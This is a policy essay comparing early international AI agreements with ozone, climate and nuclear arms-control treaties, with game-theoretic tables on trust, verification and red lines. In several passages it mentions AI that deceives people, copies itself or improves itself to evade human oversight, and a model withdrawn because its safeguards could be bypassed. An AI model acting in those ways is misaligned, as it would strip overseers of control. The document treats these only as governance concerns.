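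The end of the Cold War better explains the timing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before serious negotiations on the 1996 treaty began. Their laboratories had also gathered data from hundreds of explosions and expected to maintain existing weapons with computer simulations. The countries with the least testing experience had more to lose from a ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The complete ban would probably have come in the 1990s even without the partial one, although perhaps with less support from non-nuclear states.

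### Missiles: from SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to monitor each other's weapons without on-site inspections. By the early 1960s, each could photograph the other's missile silos from space. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

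The freeze was a shallow agreement that covered what satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which a photograph of a silo does not show. Both sides continued the arms race by fitting several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while they complied with the freeze.

Later agreements went further.

| Agreement | Main limit | Main means of checking |
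|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites, with rules for counting warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspection |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Satellites and on-site inspection |
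| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, under its own counting rules | Satellites and on-site inspection |

The modest SALT agreements built a technical basis that later negotiators used for deeper ones. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. A standing commission met to discuss complaints. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed that any missile of a type tested with multiple warheads would count as carrying them, which let them estimate warheads that satellites could not see. The Soviet Union also supplied figures on its own forces for the first time.

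They did not build much lasting trust. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and the US Senate never voted on SALT II. In 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles when the United States began to deploy new ones in Europe. After more than a decade of arms control, the two governments seemed further from a deep agreement than they had been in 1972.

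The main change was in the Soviet government. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. His government accepted inspections that its predecessors had refused as spying. Under the INF Treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other country. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. These unequal cuts fit Kydd's model of reassurance better than the easy compliance of the 1970s did.

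The complete ban on one class of missile was also easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding a single missile would prove a breach. Under a limit of 100, an inspector who found one would learn little. The INF Treaty then gave both sides three years of practice with inspections before they signed START I, which relied on them heavily. This is the clearest case in the sequence of one agreement helping the next, and both were demanding.

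START I owed much to the end of the Cold War. Negotiations began in 1982 and made slow progress until Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing, and the United States then helped pay for dismantling weapons in its successor states. SALT probably made START quicker to draft and easier to verify, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union became willing to sign.

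#### After New START

The same incentives can weaken a deep agreement. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a mutual limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades.

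A very shallow agreement briefly followed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. When the six months were over, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", title translated, August 2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should already have begun, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp 2026).

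Washington was in effect holding out for a broader agreement instead of preserving a narrower one. A limit that binds only two countries does become less attractive as a third builds up its forces, but China had little reason to join. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so equal limits would either leave China unconstrained or require very large cuts from the other two. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that China was still resisting a three-way treaty in November.

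Later that month, the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article by a Russian state news outlet. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. Whether the new declaration leads to further agreements will therefore depend on what the three governments want and can verify, rather than on its wording.

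### Who could cheat, and who could see it

| Problem | Who could cheat | Who could see it | What changed the incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A small number of chemical producers, and smugglers | Trade records and air-sampling stations | Substitutes, trade limits, the fund and new science |
| Climate | Nearly every country and industry | National reports, fuel statistics and satellites | Cheaper clean energy and national policies |
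| Nuclear tests | A few governments | Fallout detectors and seismic stations | The end of the Cold War and simulation |
| US and Soviet missiles | Two governments | Satellites, and later inspectors | New weapons, the cost of the arms race and Gorbachev's policies |

The ozone and nuclear agreements were easier to manage because few parties could cheat, but this was not enough to stop the nuclear buildup. The United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's silos throughout the 1970s and still add warheads, because their agreement allowed it and each expected the other to do the same.

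Governments' ability to detect breaches influenced what each nuclear agreement first covered. They banned tests whose fallout they could detect and froze launchers they could photograph, but left out what they could not monitor. Those omissions lasted until inspections or better instruments made monitoring possible. On ozone, scientists detected a breach through outside monitoring long after the phase-out. They reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell.

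Downs and colleagues quote an argument by Chayes and Chayes that a high chance of discovery deters a planned violation even without sanctions, because it reduces the violation's expected benefit. This deterrent works best when the benefit depends on secrecy. A hidden missile loses much of its value once the other side knows about it and can respond. A coal-fired power station produces the same electricity whether or not anyone is watching, so better reporting alone gives its owner little reason to close it.

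## Whether the first international AI agreements have deepened

Governments began making agreements on advanced AI in 2023, so only three years of results exist. The texts come from separate efforts: a series of summits, talks between the United States and China, UN negotiations on weapons, a European treaty and two new UN bodies. Most are political declarations, and none includes a penalty for breaking it.

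### The AI summits

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they agreed that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home, while accepting that countries' approaches might differ. A government could keep those promises without changing its plans. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024.

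A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further and met leading AI companies at Bletchley to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access had improved by the autumn of 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release. Cooperation on testing therefore deepened somewhat, although no international agreement required it.

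The most demanding promises of the series came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
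- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

These promises resemble red lines, but each company sets its own. No inspector checks whether companies keep them, and a company may change its approach as long as it publicly explains why. The promises also required little of some leading developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind in 2023 and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. The selection problem applies here, since some of the companies that complied best were already doing what they promised.

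Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no such framework when they signed, and all three published one in February 2025. But publishing a framework is easier than following it when following it would hurt the company's business. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let itself adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is the kind of exception a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want.

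Some lawmakers have since made safety frameworks compulsory. A law California passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish one and follow it, with fines for breaches. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can use to show they comply with its AI law, also calls for one. This is the clearest deepening since Bletchley, although it happened in domestic and European law. The Seoul summit may have contributed little, since the EU had already settled the text of its law and California could have copied frameworks that companies wrote before the summit.

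Governments made a similar promise at Seoul but did much less about it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a ministerial statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. They gave two examples of dangerous capabilities, which were meaningful help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons and an AI's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They aimed to have proposals ready for discussion at the next summit. China attended the talks but did not sign the statement.

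The statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories praise the work of the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Most of their other promises concern access to AI, jobs and energy use. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign and that discussion of AI's risks was marginal. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security, not that it was too strict.

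At New Delhi in February 2026, governments agreed on even less. Ninety countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia, endorsed the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "risk", which appears more than 15 times in the slightly longer Bletchley Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi text. Companies also made new promises, but these concerned evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). TIME reported that China was almost absent from the summit, yet it endorsed the declaration, which suggests that endorsement required little of a country.

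| Text | Countries | United States | China | Most demanding promise by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Study severe risks together and meet again |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds by the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Continue talks and set up bodies to study AI's effects on jobs and energy |
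| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Keep cooperating on voluntary projects |

Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the number of countries more than tripled and the promises on severe risk disappeared. Governments may have traded depth for breadth, but two other changes may also explain the lost promises. Each host chose the agenda, and France and India were more interested in access and investment than Britain had been. The United States also had a new administration from January 2025 that was hostile to international AI rules.

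The summits also lacked the compulsory review that helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol. They produced an international scientific report, but no government had to reconsider its commitments in response. Each host negotiated a new text, so a later summit could omit the Seoul thresholds without a vote.

### The United States and China

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

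The statement required nothing new of the United States, which had adopted the same rule as national policy in 2022. China had not publicly taken this position, so other governments could now hold it to the statement. But neither side can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The statement also covers only the decision itself, not the use of AI to detect an attack or advise the people who decide.

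President Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the results they announced were mainly about trade. In September 2026, their officials discussed AI shortly before a summit in Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue. The Biden administration had already held one with China in Geneva in May 2024, which the Lima readout mentions, though the 2026 dialogue may have been the first under Trump. The two governments were therefore restarting a dialogue that had lapsed, which is some evidence against the view that each round of talks builds on the last.

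At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold further talks on AI in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and China's one-page statement had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

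A channel for communicating about incidents is useful, and it is the easiest kind of agreement to keep because neither government gains by being unreachable in an emergency. The two governments face a coordination game, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief news report, says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. They also discussed superintelligence, though Trump did not define it. According to the American account, both leaders believe that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

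On paper this goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Everyone can recognise a decision to use a nuclear weapon, but governments could disagree for years about which other military decisions are "major" and what it means for a human to be involved. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Nothing the two governments have announced on AI is a big enough sacrifice to reassure a rival in the way Kydd's model requires.

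### Autonomous weapons

For 13 years, diplomats have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human control, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for the use of such weapons. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding.

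On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on killer robots by 2028. They again did not decide whether it would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal in 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

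Participants disagreed about how much this achieved. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it significant but accepted that people might focus on what it lacked. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that some negotiators thought it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The critics are right so far about its depth, since the decision does not require any country to change a weapons programme. But it does set a date and move the experts from listing possible elements of an agreement to writing one.

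The transformational school would recommend most features of these talks: wide membership, soft obligations, consensus and no penalties. Its main prediction has partly come true. At the first expert meeting, in 2014, five states called for a ban, and about 100 now want binding rules, which could fall short of a ban. But support has grown mostly among countries that make few such weapons, and some of the main producers still refuse. Those producers may have more to lose now than in 2014, because drones and AI have become much more important in war. The talks have moved only as fast as the most resistant states allow, as Downs warned can happen when agreements require unanimity.

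The same convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996. Canada and other willing states then left the forum and completed the landmine treaty a year later. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons have not left the forum to complete a treaty of their own.

### A European treaty and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan signed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

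The convention requires members to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, offer people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses, though they don't have to ban any. The convention exempts national defence and allows members to exclude activities that protect national security. Each member also decides whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way. The convention probably adds little for EU countries, because EU law is more specific and already prohibits some uses of AI.

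As the name "framework convention" suggests, the drafters left room for further commitments. Members will report on what they have done and meet in a regular conference, which can propose amendments. But the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force and did not have them by the end of 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and a signature alone does not bind a country to the treaty's terms.

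At the UN, governments at least did what they had promised. In September 2024 they agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed the commitment, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up both. The panel has 40 experts and publishes yearly reports that summarise evidence without recommending policies. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither may deal with military AI or impose rules.

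These bodies resemble the expert panels and regular conferences that came with the ozone and climate treaties, but they have no limits to review. They could make stricter rules easier to design if uncertainty about the risks is holding governments back. But in September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under global governance, and in February 2026 the country voted against appointing the panel's members.

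### The call for red lines and the Manchester Compact

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons, on autonomous killing, and on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

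By early December 2026, governments had made no agreement that met this demand. They had come closest on nuclear weapons, where the Lima statement matches one of the call's examples but has no enforcement. On autonomous weapons, they had given themselves until 2028 to write rules that might be optional. On systems that copy themselves or escape human control, their most specific promise was still the one ministers made at Seoul to develop thresholds. The call may have drawn attention to the idea of red lines, but a deadline set by people outside government puts little pressure on a state that wants no agreement.

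Britain has now proposed something more ambitious. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Burnham warned that self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

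1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The demands for incident reports and independent checks go beyond Bletchley, where governments only encouraged developers to be transparent. If the G20 adopted them with a real duty to let experts in, the compact would be the first text from these meetings whose implementation outsiders could verify. The plan does not yet prohibit anything specific. Burnham described AI that builds better AI without human control as a dangerous tipping point, but none of the four guardrails would forbid a company from building it. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is due to publish proposed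 standards, which may be more precise, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members, and both have recently agreed only to texts that require very little. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). By contrast, the United States acted on ozone domestically before joining an international agreement.

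### Three years compared with older treaties

Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention on ozone to the Montreal Protocol, five to get from the climate convention to Kyoto, and 33 to get from the partial nuclear test ban to the complete one. Only the ozone agreement led to a stricter one within three years, which is how long it has been since the Bletchley Declaration on AI. The lack of a stricter AI agreement so far is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

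The effects of the agreements are also hard to separate from those of other events. The change of American administration in 2025 might have weakened a strong agreement as easily as a weak one. AI has advanced so quickly that governments now face different risks, and probably different temptations, from those they discussed in 2023.

The record is better evidence of whether the early agreements created anything that a stricter one could use. Britain's institute is the best candidate. It has learned how to test advanced models, it briefed Burnham on the growing risks before the announcement, and it is drafting the standards for the G20. Britain launched the institute at the Bletchley summit, but it grew out of a government taskforce that had started work five months earlier, so Britain would probably have had something like it without the summit. The summit did connect the institute with foreign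 governments and with the companies whose models it tests. If other G20 members adopt its standards in 2027, it will be possible to trace a deeper agreement back to Bletchley.

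## Whether modest AI red lines would lead to stricter ones

Most campaigners for AI red lines want governments to begin with prohibitions that few states would openly oppose. The question-and-answer page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Critics use the same phrase to disparage weak treaties, but the campaign means it as a recommendation, because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. Whether such a start would lead to stricter rules depends largely on which prohibitions come first and what rivals could gain by breaking them.

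### Supporters and critics

The call's lead organisers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy institute. The call does not choose the red lines itself, and a critic who writes as habryka objected on the forum LessWrong that this choice was the central question. Segerie pointed to the examples on the question-and-answer page but accepted that "some red lines are pretty useless, some might even be net negative". In November 2025, *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that followed the call, still included identifying good red lines among its tasks.

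Some supporters defend the moderate tone as a way to persuade people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* argues that a flat demand to ban artificial general intelligence sounds like a refusal to discuss it, and that people do change their minds if they can speak first. This argument resembles the transformational school's view of treaties.

Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on the wording of AI red lines that go beyond the easy prohibitions. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing and drew up red lines that included a ban on AI that improves or copies itself, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024). Their text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems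 will not cross the lines. But the scientists did not have to answer to a military or an industry that might lose from these rules.

Some critics, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, want much more at once. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not merely slow down. He is criticizing a company's promise, but the objection also applies to treaties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

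The red-line campaigners have since moved beyond starting with the easy lines and waiting. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked governments, in their *Statement on RSI 2026*, to limit recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI to build better AI, until developers can do it safely. They also asked for immediate negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

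### Red lines that rivals want to keep and red lines they want to cross

The example red lines on the campaign's question-and-answer page differ widely in how much a government could gain by ignoring them. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, a news summary, lists another from the campaign, a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

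| Proposed red line | What a government could gain by crossing it alone | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | Usually little, since leaders want to control their own weapons | Proving compliance to others |
| No AI-generated child abuse images | Nothing | Catching criminals |
| No AI posing as a human | Sometimes covert influence abroad | Policing companies and fraudsters |
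| No mass surveillance or social scoring | More control over its own citizens | Other states lose little and have little reason to punish it |
| No killing by weapons without human control | A military advantage | Fear of rivals' weapons |
| No AI that improves itself without authorisation | Possibly a large and lasting lead | The work takes place inside data centres |

The nuclear red line is the closest to a rule that states would follow without an agreement, though they still have some incentive to break it. The Soviet Union, for example, built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A ban on AI-generated abuse images fits the managerial school's view of compliance, because governments agree on the aim and mainly need police and technical help.

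A widely accepted prohibition may change little. The campaign notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a rule against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. But the rule is part of a non-binding recommendation, so a government can endorse it and keep watching its own citizens.

Limits on self-improving AI resemble the prisoner's dilemma most closely. Each country might be safer if all of them held back, but a country that secretly went ahead could gain better weapons, stronger cyber defences and faster research. Its rivals might discover the breach only after it had built a lead.

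Keeping the nuclear line would therefore reveal very little about whether a state would also keep a limit on self-improvement. Suppose State A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that State B is reliable, meaning it would keep any promise it made. The table uses invented chances of catching B to show how much A should trust B after a year without a visible breach.

| Promise | Chance that an unreliable B breaks it and A finds out | A's trust in B after a year without a visible breach |
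|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launch | 0% | 50% |
| No self-improving AI, without inspectors | 10% | 53% |
| No self-improving AI, with inspectors | 60% | 71% |

As in Kydd's model, A learns nothing when B keeps a promise that an unreliable state would also keep. In the second row, B has a reason to cheat, but A would rarely notice, so A still learns almost nothing from a clean record. A's trust rises substantially only when the promise is tempting to break and A could see the breach. The nuclear line is a poor test of a partner's reliability, but it may well be worth having because it could prevent a catastrophic mistake.

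### The case for starting modestly

A first agreement could settle definitions that a later one would need. Amodei, quoted by Häggström, describes AI's role in improving AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models to write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human involvement or understanding. Banning the whole spectrum would stop ordinary engineering, so governments need to draw a line somewhere in between, and they are unlikely to work out where quickly during a crisis.

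Modest red lines could let governments practise inspection while the rules are still mild. Inspectors got such practice under the INF Treaty before START I, although the INF Treaty's own rules were strict. Officials who have already compared test results and argued over doubtful cases would know whom to call and what to ask for.

These benefits don't pass easily from one subject to another. The SALT counting rules helped later negotiators because START limited the same weapons. Knowing that a human controls a missile launch would not help an inspector work out what a company's models are doing in a data centre. A modest agreement is more useful if it covers the same subject as the strict rule governments hope to adopt later. For example, they could first require companies to report how much of their research AI carries out, and later limit that share. Some companies already measure this.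 *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* cites a figure of 26 per cent for the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude now leads, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026.

An existing body could also act quickly after an accident. When news of the ozone hole broke, negotiators already had a timetable for further talks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that a system for monitoring AI incidents can supply the evidence needed to choose, refine and enforce red lines.

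Evidence alone rarely produces binding rules. Charbel-Raphael describes work by Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper, who traced 1,002 published findings from tests of AI models. Of these, 185 concerned a named company, and only one led to binding action, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for three weeks because its safeguards could be bypassed. Supporters of a modest start could say that no international body existed to receive the other findings. Critics could reply that governments already had the findings and chose not to act. These numbers can't settle the disagreement, partly because many of the findings may not have justified a government order.

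The most important effect of modest red lines might be on what governments believe about the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's payoff is 10 if it wins a race to self-improving AI and −10 if it loses. If either state crosses the red line, there is some risk of losing control of the AI, which would give both states a payoff of −100. If both cross, neither wins the race.

| What happens | A's payoff if the risk is 5% | A's payoff if the risk is 15% |
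|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A crosses | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Only B crosses | −14.5 | −23.5 |
| Both cross | −5 | −15 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, A does better by crossing the red line whatever B does, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, A prefers to hold back as long as B does too, and would cross only if it feared that B was about to. The change happens at about 9 per cent. Joint research and incident reports could in principle move governments' estimates of the risk past that threshold without changing their values or adding penalties.

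But both governments would have to reach the same conclusion, and evidence of effective safeguards could lead them to the opposite one. Each would still need some assurance that the other was holding back. Häggström goes further, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. In this example, that argument holds only if stopping reduces the overall risk. If B will cross anyway and the risk is the same whether one state crosses or both do, A's restraint protects nobody. The argument is stronger if each additional developer adds to the risk, or if one developer's restraint makes others hesitate.

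### The case against

Critics worry that a weak agreement will take the place of a strong one. A government that has signed something can tell voters it has dealt with the problem, and officials have limited time to negotiate. A commenter on *An AGI emergency eject criteria consensus*, a discussion of when everyone should agree to stop developing AI, warns that with such criteria in place "everyone will continue uninterrupted until then". Companies may treat everything short of a red line as approved.

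Companies are continuing AI development anyway, and without an agreed stopping point nobody would know when to object. False assurance from modest red lines does harm only if people would otherwise have demanded more. The partial nuclear test ban may have done this kind of harm by quieting public protest. An agreement that prevented the most visible AI accidents could likewise weaken support for rules on less visible work.

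An unreliable state could also keep the easy limits and wait to cheat until a strict one is worth breaking. In the worked example on starting small, the partners expose this kind of cheat by raising the stakes no more than a third per round. But progress in AI can raise the stakes even when the text of the agreement stays the same. If the value of breaking a fixed limit doubles every year, an unreliable state is better off waiting.

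Supporters of a modest start can reply that a strict treaty faces the same danger from its first day, with more at stake, and that nobody has shown how to get the United States and China to sign one now. Critics would answer that the two governments have never had to refuse a strict treaty publicly, because negotiators keep offering them easier agreements.

### Eight rises at one conference a year

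In the worked example, the stakes reach full size after eight increases. If governments began with a modest agreement in 2027 and then raised the stakes at one conference a year, they would reach full stakes in 2035. By 2030, after three increases, the agreement would be at about a quarter of its final depth.

Leading figures in AI expect important changes well before 2035. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet build its own successors without people but may be able to soon. Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly who signed the Global Call, expects humanity to meet an intelligence higher than its own within a few years. These are judgements, but recent progress has been fast. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) reports in *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve* (title translated, 2026) that Anthropic has three unreleased models, dating from August,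 September and November 2026. Those four months are a third of the time between two annual conferences.

The UN has begun to discuss AI safeguards on shorter timelines. In November, the UN secretary-general urged countries to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes AI as evolving faster than the rules meant to contain it.

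Meeting more often would help less than one might expect. Suppose the two states meet every three months and all the yearly values in the example stay the same. An unreliable state loses much less by waiting three months than by waiting a year, so it will betray early only if the stakes rise by no more than about 9 per cent per meeting. At that rate, the stakes would take 27 rises, or nearly seven years, to reach full size.

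Catching a cheat sooner would make a much bigger difference. Suppose inspectors notice a betrayal within three months, and the cheat gains only a quarter as much as before, or 0.75 times the stake. The same unreliable state would gain about 1.6 times the stake by cooperating indefinitely, so it would keep its word even at full stakes, and its partner wouldn't need to protect itself by raising the stakes gradually.

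This calculation assumes that the gain ends when inspectors discover the breach. A few months of secret AI self-improvement might instead give a state a lead that its rivals could never close, leaving them no effective way to punish it. Inspectors would have to notice the preparations, such as a large new training run, before the state had gained much from them.

### Four ways to speed up the deepening

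Governments could agree on inspection before they agree on limits. Letting inspectors in makes cheating harder to hide, so a state or company that agrees to inspection gives better evidence of good faith than one that makes a promise about nuclear launches. Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect want auditors to decide what to test and publish the results independently.

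Inspectors from a rival country are harder to accept, because they might copy a model or learn how a company trained it. Computer scientists could look for ways to confirm compliance with a limit without revealing much else. They could start before there is a treaty, as seismologists did for the complete test ban, though they would probably need access to real data centres to test their methods.

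Fixed review dates are simpler to agree on. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to reconsider their limits at least every four years, which is too slow for AI. A treaty could instead require a review every six months, or whenever a developer trains a markedly more capable model. But a review achieves little if members can meet, disagree and leave the old rule in place. Amodei proposes a stronger procedure for a domestic law. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, a company could not use it to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. States that did not yet trust each other would find it hard to give an international agency such power.

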